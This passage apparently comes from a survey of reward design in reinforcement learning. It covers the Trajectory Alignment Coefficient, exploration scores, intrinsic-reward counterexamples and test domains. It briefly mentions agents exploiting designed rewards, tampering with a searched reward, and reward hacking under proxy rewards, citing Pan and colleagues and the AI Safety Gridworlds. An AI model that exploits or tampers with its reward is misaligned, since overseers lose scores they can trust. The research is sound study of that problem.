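The distances also require the true reward as a formula, which designers rarely have. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's preferences instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares how the person and the reward rank the same pairs of outcomes:

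σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a reward gives a self-driving car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The safe trip, the parked car, the crash and this policy form six pairs. The person and the reward agree on five, so the coefficient σ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. This seems fairly high, although the one disagreement is about a 10 percent risk of crashing.

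In a study with 11 practitioners, participants chose the better of two rewards 65 percent of the time without the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and 93 percent of the time with it. But the preferences used to compute the coefficient came from the task's true score, so participants who saw it had part of the answer. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners adjusted eight weights to make a simulated spacecraft land on a pad, and the preferences came from a person who had watched video clips. Agents landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts with rewards designed using the coefficient and 20 percent with rewards designed without it. Both figures have standard errors of about 20 points. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

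The coefficient can detect only errors that affect the runs being compared. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it to evaluate their rewards on 500 runs by agents learning from the true reward. An agent that learned from the designed reward might find exploits that appear in none of those runs.

### Scores for exploration

Researchers sometimes want to judge an agent by how well it explores, without using a task reward. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested three scores for this on recordings of up to seven agents in three Atari games and the building game Minecraft. Input entropy measures how widely an agent's observations vary, information gain measures how much the observations reveal about the game's rules, and empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it observes next. They correlated each score with the task reward and with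 similarity to human players.

| Score | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Human similarity was the overlap between the simplified screen images that the agent and the human players had seen. An agent that sees more of a game will tend to score higher on both human similarity and input entropy, which may explain part of the 0.89 correlation between them. The correlations come from only 26 agent-game pairs and do not show what would happen if an agent maximised one of these scores.

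Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, studied that case mathematically. They imagine a machine with a display that shows random digits and colours, and an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display, and playing with the display. If the alarm rings, the agent will hear it either way.

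Inspecting is more informative than playing. An agent that inspects can still imitate the display by tossing coins, because it already knows how the display works. An agent that plays can never be sure that a silent alarm will stay silent. But under a standard bonus for rarely seen observations, every optimal policy skips the inspection if the score covers at least 64 steps. Rewards for surprising observations and for empowerment also favour the display.

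Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs can fail too. Suppose there are 16 equally likely possibilities, described by four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, revealing all four bits at once gives 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. Revealing three bits one at a time gives 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers to learn less. A reward for information gain avoids this problem because it is 4 for the first option and 3 for the second.

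Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always rewards better exploration if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent rules none of them out. Their counterexamples are artificial and concern perfect maximisers, not learners, but they are still a good reason to use a novelty bonus as a control rather than as the final score.

### Where to run the tests

Test domains differ in how anyone knows the true objective, and so in which questions they can answer.

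| Domain | How the true objective is known | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging grids | Researchers define it, usually as food eaten, and can often calculate the best possible score. | Does a designed reward help a learner with a particular limit? (Singh and colleagues; Sorg and colleagues) |
| MiniGrid, a set of small worlds with keys and doors | The program records whether the agent completed the task. | Does a searched reward work on a new task, and does it survive a chance to tamper? (Metoyer) |
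| AI Safety Gridworlds | Each world has a hidden performance function. | What does an agent do when its visible reward leaves out something important? (Leike and colleagues) |
| Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators | Researchers choose one reward as the true one and alter it to create proxies. | Does a wrong reward do more harm as learners improve, and can feedback repair it? (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt; *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*) |
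| Atari games | Researchers usually treat the game score as the objective, though it may not match what people want. | Does a learned bonus help a neural network score higher? (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Mathematics with checkable answers | A program compares the final answer with the correct one. | Does a model that rewards itself become more accurate, and for how long? (He and colleagues) |
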